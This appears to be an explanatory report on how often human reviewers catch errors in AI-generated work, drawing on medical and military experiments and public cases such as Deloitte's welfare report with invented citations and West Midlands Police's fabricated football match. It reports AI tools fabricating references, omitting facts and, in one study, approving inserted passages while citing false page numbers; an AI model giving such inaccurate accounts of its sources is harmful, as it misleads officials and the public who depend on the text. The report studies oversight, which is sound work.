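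Omissions are common where researchers have looked for them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. The paper, whose lead author works at an AI-evaluation firm, also reports a test of whether a second model could find omissions by comparing a note with the transcript of the consultation. The researchers gave models pairs of notes, one sound and one with a planted flaw, and recorded how often the flawed note scored lower, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Across eight setups, the models scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

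Omissions are probably harder for a model to catch because they leave no text to question. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar gap for lists of words. The reviewing models caught 71% to 86% of wrongly added entries, but the two smaller models found only 10% to 15% of the missing ones. The largest found more, but it also proposed many additions that did not belong.

Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model first list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. Their best version still detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it raised false alarms on 6.2% of sound ones. A person can follow the same procedure, but they have to read the source to make the list.

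Software can also suggest omissions for a person to judge. Two clinicians reviewed 250 suggestions from *OmitEHR* (2026). At least one of them judged 56.4% to be meaningful omissions, but both did so for only 28.4%. This supports Relins and Birks's point about accuracy, because even specialists with the record in front of them often disagreed about what a summary should have included.

The UK Home Office had this problem when it tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) says that specialists checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete before caseworkers saw them. Caseworkers then reviewed interview transcripts 23 minutes faster per case than a comparison group, but that figure does not include the specialists' time.

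In April 2026 a member of parliament asked how the department would keep such summaries from caseworkers. The minister began the written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), with the human-in-the-loop principle and said that decision-makers could not use the tool to decide a claim. But a caseworker can personally make the decision and still not know what the summary omitted. The applicant might know, but according to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, the Home Office does not share the summaries with applicants.

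### Which work is cheaper to check than to do?

Relins and Birks's argument is too strong for tasks where finding an answer takes much longer than checking it. The Home Office also tested a search assistant that finds and summarises country policy information and gives references. Caseworkers using it saved an average of 37 minutes per case. This saving is not directly comparable with that from the interview summary tool, because the tasks differed and staff logged their own times. But some users of the interview summaries said they saved little time because the summaries gave no source references.

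References in generated text help only if someone checks them, because a model can cite a page for text that isn't there. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in data taken from published studies and asked a model to review the data. The model missed most of the errors. It also approved three of four random passages that the researchers had inserted, and for two of these it cited page numbers where the text supposedly appeared.

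Lawyers have had a similar dispute. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the work of verifying AI output can cancel out the gains from using AI in legal practice. A practitioner's reply in Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that he offers no new empirical evidence and that lawyers want gains on particular parts of a file. A government case may likewise contain some tasks where AI helps and others where checking its output cancels out the gain.

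| Task | What a proper check involves | Cheaper than doing it by hand? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the rule that applies to a case | Opening the cited passage | Yes, though a more relevant rule may exist |
| Extracting a date or part number from a form | Looking at the form | Yes |
| Drafting a letter from facts the official supplied | Reading the letter | Yes |
| Writing code with good tests | Running the tests and reviewing the code | Usually |
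| Summarising a benefits file or asylum interview | Reading the file or transcript | Barely |
| Ranking 300 intelligence reports | Reading the low-ranked reports too | Only if the analyst samples them |
| Predicting which military units will struggle | Redoing the analysis | No |

The code entry includes the word "usually" because tests cover only the cases their writers thought of. Relins and Birks cite research in which programs that passed automated tests were often still unfit for use.

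An agency can also measure a general-purpose model's error rate if it gives the model a narrow enough task. Abrams and Choi trained GPT-4.1 further on police stops, from a set of 41,332, that attorneys had already classified as legal or illegal. It identified illegal stops with over 90% accuracy, and reached 95% on the 85% of cases where it was most confident. An agency could send the other 15% to a lawyer. Relins and Birks classify a system by its underlying model, so they would still call this general-purpose AI. Their concern about changes between versions applies here, but their claim that accuracy cannot be measured does not. The measurement is limited because the model works from the officer's account of the stop and can't tell whether that account is true.

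Officials also make mistakes without AI. When Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from public collections, every note differed from its transcript in at least one material way. Missing facts were the most common type of difference, though the standard was strict, since a good short note leaves things out deliberately. CREST's *From narratives to insight* describes missing fields in UK police records too. An agency should therefore compare the errors in AI-assisted work with those its staff make unaided. A tool that leaves out one letter in a hundred files could be an improvement on caseworkers who miss three.

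### Narrow tools first, and a pause

Relins and Birks recommend that a police force use a narrow tool wherever one would work and the force has the data and expertise to build it. If the force chooses a general-purpose model instead, it should document why. They accept that a narrow tool will often be impractical and that narrow tools have also caused harm in criminal justice. They prefer narrow tools because the errors of such tools can be measured. That is a good reason to use simple extraction software for dates on a standard form.

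More controversially, Relins and Birks propose pausing all operational police use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed evaluation methods for specific police tasks and produced enough findings with them. An independent regulator would decide when the evidence was sufficient, and could require a new evaluation or suspend a tool when its model changed. They acknowledge that no country has such a regulator and that the qualified evaluators it would need do not yet exist. They want the evidence first because a force that has already paid for a tool and come to depend on it will find it hard to withdraw.

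A pause would give up any savings in the meantime. Humberside Police estimates that its assistant, Cecil, could save more than 23,000 officer hours a year, according to Think Digital Partners' *AI assistant Cecil could save police 23,000 hours a year, trial finds* (2025). The independent trials of AI-written reports make projections like the force's own hard to accept without further testing. A stronger objection is that removing the official tools could push more AI use out of supervisors' sight. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some officers already use public AI tools.

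A pause could also make the missing evidence harder to collect. Participants in the workshop that Ogbonna and colleagues describe wanted tests in live police work, starting with less sensitive cases such as shoplifting and then moving to sexual offences. The College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing* sets out a study of one assistant in two British forces. Relins and Birks argue, however, that evaluation running alongside deployment will never catch up with new uses, because creating one only requires writing a prompt.

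Their argument for a pause is strong for summaries that inform charging or child protection decisions, where a proper check means rereading the file, but weak for a policy search that takes an officer to the relevant page. A force could allow the search tool now and restrict the summaries to trials in which a second officer works from the original file, so that researchers can compare what each officer found.

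## How often do reviewers catch errors?

Researchers usually measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting a known number of them. The share that a reviewer catches is the detection rate, which can be very low even when experts review other experts' work. At a major machine-learning conference, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that experimenters had inserted, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). Because reviewers can miss errors in human work too, a study needs a comparison group to show that AI made them careless.

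Many experiments measure over-reliance instead of the detection rate. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of a model's wrong answers on which the person's decision matched the model's. Someone with 40% over-reliance disagreed with 60% of the wrong answers, which is close to a detection rate of 60%. The two measures can differ because a person who agrees with a wrong answer may have made the same mistake independently.

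### Doctors given wrong advice

The most direct evidence on how often reviewers catch generative AI's errors comes from medicine. From June to August 2025, researchers in Pakistan asked 44 physicians to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. The physicians could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o). Half got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

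The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the group with planted errors scored an average of 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The group with planted errors put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

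These averages seem to cover all six cases, including the three where both groups had sound advice. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, the physicians still reached the right diagnosis in roughly 60% of them. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, and the others had no planted error to catch, so the 60% is not quite a detection rate. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether physicians would have done better without it.

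Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce the damage from wrong advice. 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true gain could be small.

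The traffic light combined the ratings of three other language models, so machines helped the physicians decide where to look. An error that all three models missed would probably have got a reassuring colour. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so an agency can't tell whether the cheaper of the two would be enough on its own.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

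| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were single categories, so these figures don't measure how well the same radiologists would review a page of generated prose.

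### Cadets identifying aircraft

The closest evidence on soldiers also comes from a task without generated text. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right.

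In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include the trials in which the algorithm was right, which were about half of the total. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%. Both groups resisted wrong advice far more often than the radiologists did.

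Cadets also responded more than the public to information about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it was still being tested. The public switched at almost the same rate in both conditions.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' better results, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets may simply have been better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right in the practice rounds, while the public got 52%, about the same as guessing. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but not for every other difference between the public and people admitted to West Point. The public also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI tools had become far more familiar.

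Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and call this algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high. It is based on about as many trials as there were easier rounds in which an algorithm gave any advice, so it seems to include rounds where the advice matched the participant's first answer and there was nothing to change.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same task to 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. People with a middling background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after an algorithm's advice, with a predicted rate that peaked at 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. They attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence.

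However, their measure counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The 2026 study looked separately at wrong advice and found no significant link between people's AI background and their errors. Its sample was much smaller and its analysis did not look for a peak in the middle, so the earlier pattern may still hold. But that pattern is weak evidence that teaching officers more about AI will make them better at rejecting bad advice.

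### Professionals who knew that the AI discriminated

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers would correct a biased system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game that measured whether they would repay a loan. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between pairs of these people as job or loan applicants, and earned more if the applicants they chose did well.

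Some of the professionals worked alone. Others received recommendations from either a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The models were conventional prediction software, not generative AI. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned those with the generic model that it could lead them to discriminate.

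The warning made little difference. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. They tended to favour women when working alone, but discriminated against women and Italians when using the generic model. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because participants gave the advice little weight. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the advice still changed which groups they favoured.

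The experiment is better evidence about motive than about detection, because participants did not have to discover that the generic model discriminated. Following either model would have earned most of them more than their own choices did. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A benefits official with a target for closing files has a similar conflict. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions.

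In three Dutch experiments reported in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) did not find that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. Among citizens they found "selective adherence", a tendency to follow advice more when it fits a stereotype. They did not find this among 1,345 civil servants, whom they surveyed shortly after a scandal over an algorithm used to check childcare benefits. They suggest, plausibly, that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, but they had not measured the same officials before it.

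Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people trust a machine more than a person. The trials with physicians compare how physicians perform when given correct and incorrect advice. This comparison matters more for oversight because an official who trusts a chatbot as much as a colleague could still accept the mistakes of both.

### What makes errors easier or harder to catch

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before they form their own, an effect called anchoring. This may be one reason the cadets, who had to answer before they saw any advice, did so much better than the radiologists, who saw the suggestion with the image. The tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

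*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check independently. Reviewers may therefore defer too readily to summaries of long files. Horowitz and Kahn likewise found that people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds always came last, and one of the aircraft's features could be completely hidden, so tiredness and a sensible reliance on advice may both have contributed. The result therefore can't show how workload alone affects error detection. Fatigue from approving an agent's actions one after another is a related problem.

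Rare errors are probably harder to catch than common ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In the trials with physicians, half of the recommendations given to the groups that received planted errors were wrong. An official, by contrast, may read a hundred sound summaries before a faulty one, and by then would reasonably expect the next to be sound.

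A more accurate model can serve the public better even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a model makes errors in 10 of every 100 drafts and reviewers catch 60% of them, so 4 faulty drafts get through. A better model makes errors in only 2 of every 100, but reviewers trust it more and catch just 20%, so fewer than 2 faulty drafts get through. However, the reviewers now contribute very little, and an agency that still assumes they catch 60% will be badly prepared if an update makes the model less accurate.

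Fluent writing is often suggested as a cause of missed errors, but the evidence is limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the fluent style of ChatGPT's answers, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident prose increases automation bias, but notes that the studies it identified did not test this directly. A direct test would give people the same wrong advice in polished and clumsy versions.

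Explanations have a mixed record in helping reviewers catch errors. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who received ChatGPT's explanations did worse when its answer was wrong. It also cites a study in which people answering medical questions with access to AI checked facts less often and performed worse. In *From Text to Trust*, participants predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, with help from a prediction model. Adding a language model's analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or over-reliance, whether they saw the analysis all at once or in sequence.

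*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes remedies that help people understand how reliable a system is, such as explanations, from those that make people consider the evidence themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that favours the second approach. It found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify output independently. For a benefits summary, that suggests showing the official the hospital letters instead of adding a paragraph explaining the model's conclusion.

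Domain knowledge has the most consistent support. When given wrong advice, the very experienced radiologists kept more than twice as much of their accuracy as the inexperienced ones, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. But expertise is narrow, and Mitchell and colleagues note that experts over-rely on AI particularly when they work slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. An analyst who knows one region's armed forces well may have little advantage when checking a summary about another region's.

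General training about AI looks less useful. Planted errors still misled the physicians in Pakistan after twenty hours of it, though the trial had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without it. The result adds to the doubt about whether awareness of automation bias, which the EU AI Act requires, is enough for reviewers to resist it.

Accountability probably affects detection too, but these experiments don't isolate its effect. The Dutch civil servants had just seen colleagues blamed for trusting an algorithm, and the human resources and banking professionals were paid for picking good performers, not for treating applicants fairly. Both results suggest that people respond to what they expect to be held accountable for. A trial could test this by telling some randomly chosen reviewers that they will have to justify each decision to a supervisor.

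### When the AI is right

A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide accurately, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. The overall benefit of AI assistance therefore depends on how often the AI is right and how often people notice when it is wrong.

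Results also depend on the task. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial with 50 physicians and found that access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnoses. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* cites another trial, on choosing treatments and weighing risks, in which access to a model improved physicians' decisions. The physicians with AI still did not outperform the model alone.

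Gaube and colleagues call it "synergy" when a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. This seems to be less common than many people assume. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, pooled 106 experiments and found that combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Measured against that same baseline, they tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating content. Most of those experiments predate current models, but the later trials with physicians don't overturn the result.

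Reviewers add the most when they know something the model doesn't, and agencies could design the work around those cases. A real official may know that a claimant's phone number has changed or that a form is missing, whereas the physicians worked on written cases prepared in advance. These results therefore don't show that agencies should let a model decide alone whenever it scores higher, though a human reviewer doesn't automatically make a good model safer.

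### Does relying on AI erode skill?

Over-reliance affects individual decisions made with AI, while skill loss develops more slowly, as people get worse at the task itself and so less able to oversee a machine that does it. Mitchell and colleagues connect skill loss to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when intervention matters most.

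The best measured evidence comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths on video. In procedures without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the tool and 22.4% afterwards. Something else, such as the mix of patients, may also have changed between the two periods, and the AI was not generative. Still, the researchers were right to measure what doctors could do without the tool.

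Much of the other evidence is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who use language models to write essays, but brain activity during a task doesn't show how well someone could do it unaided a year later. They also cite developers who say they feel distant from code they are supposed to review, but these are self-reports, and people don't always judge their own abilities accurately.

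Some doctors in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* named deskilling as a risk of AI, but the study was a small pretest of interview questions and did not measure any loss of skill.

New staff may be more likely to miss errors than experienced staff. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who learn a job with AI may never develop the knowledge needed to take over from it. A caseworker who has seen only summaries may miss signs of a relapse in a hospital letter that a colleague who has read full files for ten years would recognise. The argument is persuasive, but an agency would need to test both groups on unsummarised files to know how large the difference is.

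### From an experiment to an office or headquarters

An agency should not assume that a detection rate from any of these experiments applies to its own reviewers. The rates vary too widely, from 1 in 79 for peer reviewers to about 9 in 10 for cadets who already had their own answer. The tasks are also very different from reading a 140-page file. Most require a diagnosis, a category or a choice between two options, and most involve an error planted in the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not test omission errors, in which people fail to act because a system gave no alert. The missing hospital letter is much closer to an omission error.

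Reviewers can perform better or worse in laboratory studies than they would at work. Participants know they are being studied and see errors often, which should make them more alert than officials on a normal day. But they may also do worse because their mistakes harm no one and they can't call a colleague or question the claimant. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the balance probably differs between a benefits office and a military headquarters under attack.

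*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a field trial that gives some reason for optimism. The trial examined whether doctors in real consultations simply adopted a chatbot's assessments. Software could not reliably distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which the paper treats as compelling evidence against direct copying. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the doctors. The comparison included no planted errors, so it can't show whether the doctors would have caught one.

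The findings about what helps reviewers are more likely to transfer to other settings than the percentages. If domain knowledge, or forming a view before seeing the machine's answer, helps in a hospital, it probably helps in an intelligence unit too. Each organisation has to measure how much each of these helps, using its own staff and files, for example by planting errors in routine work.

Experiments on individuals also miss errors caused by the organisation. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such a procedure could approve the wrong target despite passing every test of automation bias.

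## What happened when staff review was the safeguard?

Outside experiments, nobody knows where all the errors are, so the evidence on staff review in ordinary government work comes from interviews and mistakes that became public.

### The Copilot trial in Australia

In May and June 2024, Lamchek and Trieu interviewed 14 people involved in trials of Microsoft's Copilot at two large units of the Australian government (*Risk Regulation of Generative AI*, 2026). Copilot summarised documents and meetings, drafted emails and slides, and used the agencies' internal files to answer questions. Thirteen of the interviewees used Copilot themselves, and ten had some responsibility for managing its risks.

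The risk managers had few options because Copilot was a finished product that they could not take apart or modify. Agencies tested whether it worked with their computer systems, relied on Microsoft's assurances about data security, and gave the first users training that Microsoft had designed. Each user was then responsible for judging whether an answer was true.

Most interviewees thought the risk of spreading false information was low, because they used Copilot on material they could check. Someone who doubted a meeting summary could go back to the recording, or might know the subject well enough to spot the mistake. Copilot also listed the internal documents it had used for an answer. Some users said that opening these documents let them see when an answer relied on outdated ones and correct it before using it.

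Staff review worked as intended there, but it didn't suit every task. The list could include documents the user had no permission to open. Long documents and recordings took a lot of work to check, and one interviewee wished Copilot would point to the exact passage it was summarising. Others said that for some tasks, fixing the output was more trouble than working without Copilot.

Lamchek and Trieu are more worried about searches for information. In an ordinary web search, an official scans the results, decides which sites look relevant and reads them, using some judgment at each step. A chatbot gives an answer directly, so the official has to exercise all that judgment in one final check. They think that check is more likely to fail, which seems right, since the official never sees the sources the chatbot passed over.

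One agency supported a cybersecurity project in which a language model wrote up technical information for junior analysts. The officer who assessed the project's risks was satisfied that a person would check each write-up and that the model would not make the final decision. But if the junior analysts do the checking, they need the same expertise that the tool is meant to supply.

Staff could also run out of time to review Copilot's output. One interviewee suggested that an officer who receives hundreds of emails a day from the public might let Copilot answer them and send the replies unread, though the interviewee had not seen this happen. Lamchek and Trieu argue that users who are short of time, knowledge or experience can easily become careless, but they did not measure how often this happens, and they describe no incident in which a Copilot error caused harm. Their interviewees were also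 helping to run or test a new product, so they may have been more careful than the average official would be two years later.

The study is stronger evidence about how agencies assigned the work of checking. Agencies rated the risk as low because they trusted users to check the tool's output, but the study describes no test of whether users were able to do this or did it. Lamchek and Trieu recommend giving staff enough time to exercise judgment, and warn against using the tool to justify a heavier workload. For riskier uses, such as chatbots that advise the public, they want agencies and developers to have duties as well as users.

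Few staff labelled AI-generated text. Official guidance suggested that they consider marking briefings that contained AI-generated information, but many interviewees had never seen an important document marked. Some thought a label was unnecessary once a person had checked the text, and another said labels gave the impression of poor work. These reasons are understandable, but without a label, the next reader doesn't know that the text may need a different kind of check.

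### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the rules and software behind penalties for jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. The report had no label disclosing the use of AI, cited academic works that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

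Deloitte was responsible for the content, and the department accepted the report before publishing it. The department's staff could see the footnotes, but the original version did not disclose any use of generative AI.

Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, found the problem when he noticed that the report credited a colleague at his university with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The department published a corrected version in October, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed. Deloitte did not publicly blame the model for the false references, though it is the most likely source.

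The unchanged recommendations are only partly reassuring. The review may well have reached sound conclusions from interviews and system records and added the references as support. But a reader who finds that some sources are invented has good reason to doubt claims that are harder to check, including those about the software.

### West Midlands Police and a match that never happened

In October 2025, a safety group in Birmingham, England, decided that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa the following month. West Midlands Police had given the group a risk assessment that referred to an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham, which had never taken place.

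The force was responsible for checking its own intelligence. Members of the safety group could read the claim, but they couldn't see where it came from. After people outside the force challenged the evidence, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told a parliamentary committee that the match had come from a Google search. He corrected this in a letter to the committee in January 2026, having just learned that the false result came from Microsoft's Copilot.

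The force failed to catch the error and then to trace it, even when members of parliament asked about it. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he retired within days. The false match was one of several faults that the police inspectorate found in the force's evidence. Removing it might not have changed the decision about the supporters, and Copilot doesn't explain the other faults.

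Both this error and Deloitte's were easy to detect, unlike an omission from a long file. Anyone can look up a football fixture in a minute, and a junior consultant could have searched for every reference in a day or two. More expertise would have helped very little. Someone needed to be assigned to look up each factual claim, and either nobody was or the person assigned failed to do it.

### A social worker who knew what the client had said

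Staff review worked better in a case from British social care. A social worker told researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, about an AI transcription tool's summary. It indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, but the client had never mentioned suicide.

The social worker caught the error because they knew what the client had said. A manager approving the record would have had only the summary, unless they checked the transcript or recording. A colleague who took over the case a year later would probably have believed the summary, and might have treated the client as at risk. A false warning like this is especially likely to stay in the record, because ignoring a real one could be disastrous.

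This is one person's account, and it doesn't show how often social workers miss such errors. But it suggests that the best time to check a summary is soon after the conversation, while the person who was there still remembers it. An agency that leaves summaries until the end of the week loses some of that advantage, even if the same person checks them.

### Reports to Congress

The Pentagon's use of GenAI.mil to write reports for Congress differs from these cases because no error has become public. Two officials have described the practice in public, both as a success.

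DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reports an account that Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, gave in April. A team that owed Congress a report was short of people. Glassman told them to use GenAI.mil and do the best they could, because he was not willing to tell Congress there would be no report. About a week later, the team told him it was the best report they had written in five years.

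Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave a similar example in June at a Hudson Institute event, *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). He described loading all the relevant papers into the system and having it draft an annual report in five hours instead of 200.

Neither official named the report or said who had checked the draft, what they had compared it with, or whether they had found mistakes. It is unclear whether Michael's five hours included checking. In Glassman's account, the team that produced the report also judged its quality, and he did not indicate what they based that judgment on. Rogelberg asked the department for comment and got no response.

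Michael's interviewer raised the risk of hallucinations and asked how engaged staff would be if they were outsourcing work to a model. Michael pointed to written policies and to an hour-long training that he said 50,000 people had signed up for. He compared the rules to those for using a web browser at work. That comparison covers misuse, such as looking up something the department forbids, but not an employee who follows every rule and sends Congress a false statement about a programme's cost.

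If Michael's figures are right, staff could spend 50 hours checking the draft against the papers and still save 145 hours. They would also have the papers to hand, since they had just loaded them into the system. It is not known whether they do this, but there is some reason to doubt it, because Glassman's team had too few people to begin with and he described the workforce as "pressurized" to use the technology.

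Congress requires these reports to oversee the department. It is their last reviewer, and it has less to go on than the people who write them. Committee staff may know a programme well, but they don't normally have the papers behind each statement. According to Rogelberg, Congress required 500 reports from the department in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020. Faster drafting will help the Pentagon meet its deadlines but won't give Congress more time to read the reports.

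### Who caught the errors?

| Case | Who was supposed to check | Who noticed a problem | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot trial in Australia | The official using it | The same official, in the examples interviewees gave | Before using the text |
| Deloitte report | Deloitte, then the department | An academic | After publication |
| West Midlands Police | The force | People outside the force | After the decision on supporters |
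| Social care summary | The social worker | The social worker | On reading the summary |
| Reports to Congress | Not publicly known | Nobody, as far as is known | Not applicable |

Assigned reviewers succeeded when they had the source or had witnessed the events. In the two cases that outsiders exposed, the people who produced the text had passed it to an organisation that had little reason to suspect it. The department trusted a large consultancy, and the safety group trusted the police. Each probably assumed that the organisation it trusted had checked the text.

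Luck also played a part in exposing the errors. Many people could have looked up Deloitte's references, but Rudge happened to know the supposed author of one of the books. If the model had invented a book by an obscure academic abroad, the report might still be on the department's website. The police assessment attracted scrutiny because the decision to exclude Israeli supporters was a national controversy. A false claim in the paperwork for an ordinary league match would probably have gone unnoticed.

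Relying on luck to catch mistakes is risky when they have consequences within hours. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, citing a CNN report, says that military aircraft were already in the air for an operation to intercept a Chinese ship when officials realised that a chatbot-assisted report had misidentified the cargo. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently confirm the incident.

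### Why public cases cannot give an error rate

Calculating an error rate requires counts of all the errors and all the documents, which public cases don't provide. Suppose reviewers in one office catch 19 of the 20 false statements in its drafts, while reviewers in another office miss the only false statement in theirs. Each office might end up with one news story about a missed error. Readers couldn't tell from those stories that the first office caught 95% of its false statements and the second caught none.

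The cases also don't show which errors are most common. Outsiders exposed the Deloitte and West Midlands errors because both involved claims the public could check. If a summary of a disability file leaves out a hospital letter, nobody outside the benefits office can tell, because the file is private. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent invented references and underrepresent omissions. An agency that relied only on these cases might have its staff check every footnote but not look for missing evidence.

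Journalists probably also pay more attention to an invented book when a chatbot is involved than to a reference that a consultant copied wrongly, so public cases can't show whether AI-assisted documents contain more errors than others.

The number of documents may be even harder to establish, because organisations don't know how much of their work involves AI. Between June and August 2025, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people who govern or use AI in the UK public sector (*Fault Lines*, 2026). Several worried that council staff were using ChatGPT "secretly" or unsafely, including by entering sensitive case notes. One mentioned that council traffic to ChatGPT included well over a thousand users a month. Lyu and colleagues also cite a Local Government Association report that found 95% of UK councils were using or exploring generative AI.

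Hidden use also affects error counts. If a caseworker pastes notes into ChatGPT and copies the answer into a child's file, a manager who later finds a mistake will probably attribute it to the caseworker. The council will record a human error, if it records anything, and may continue to believe that it only needs to check its approved AI tools.

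## What can monitoring of a deployed system detect?

Monitoring should produce a count of the errors in AI-written text, but a council can't count them if it doesn't know which of its files contain such text. Memorandum M-25-21 already requires US civil agencies to monitor high-impact AI. Tests before launch can't replace monitoring, because the testers choose the conditions and a language model can answer the same prompt differently the next time.

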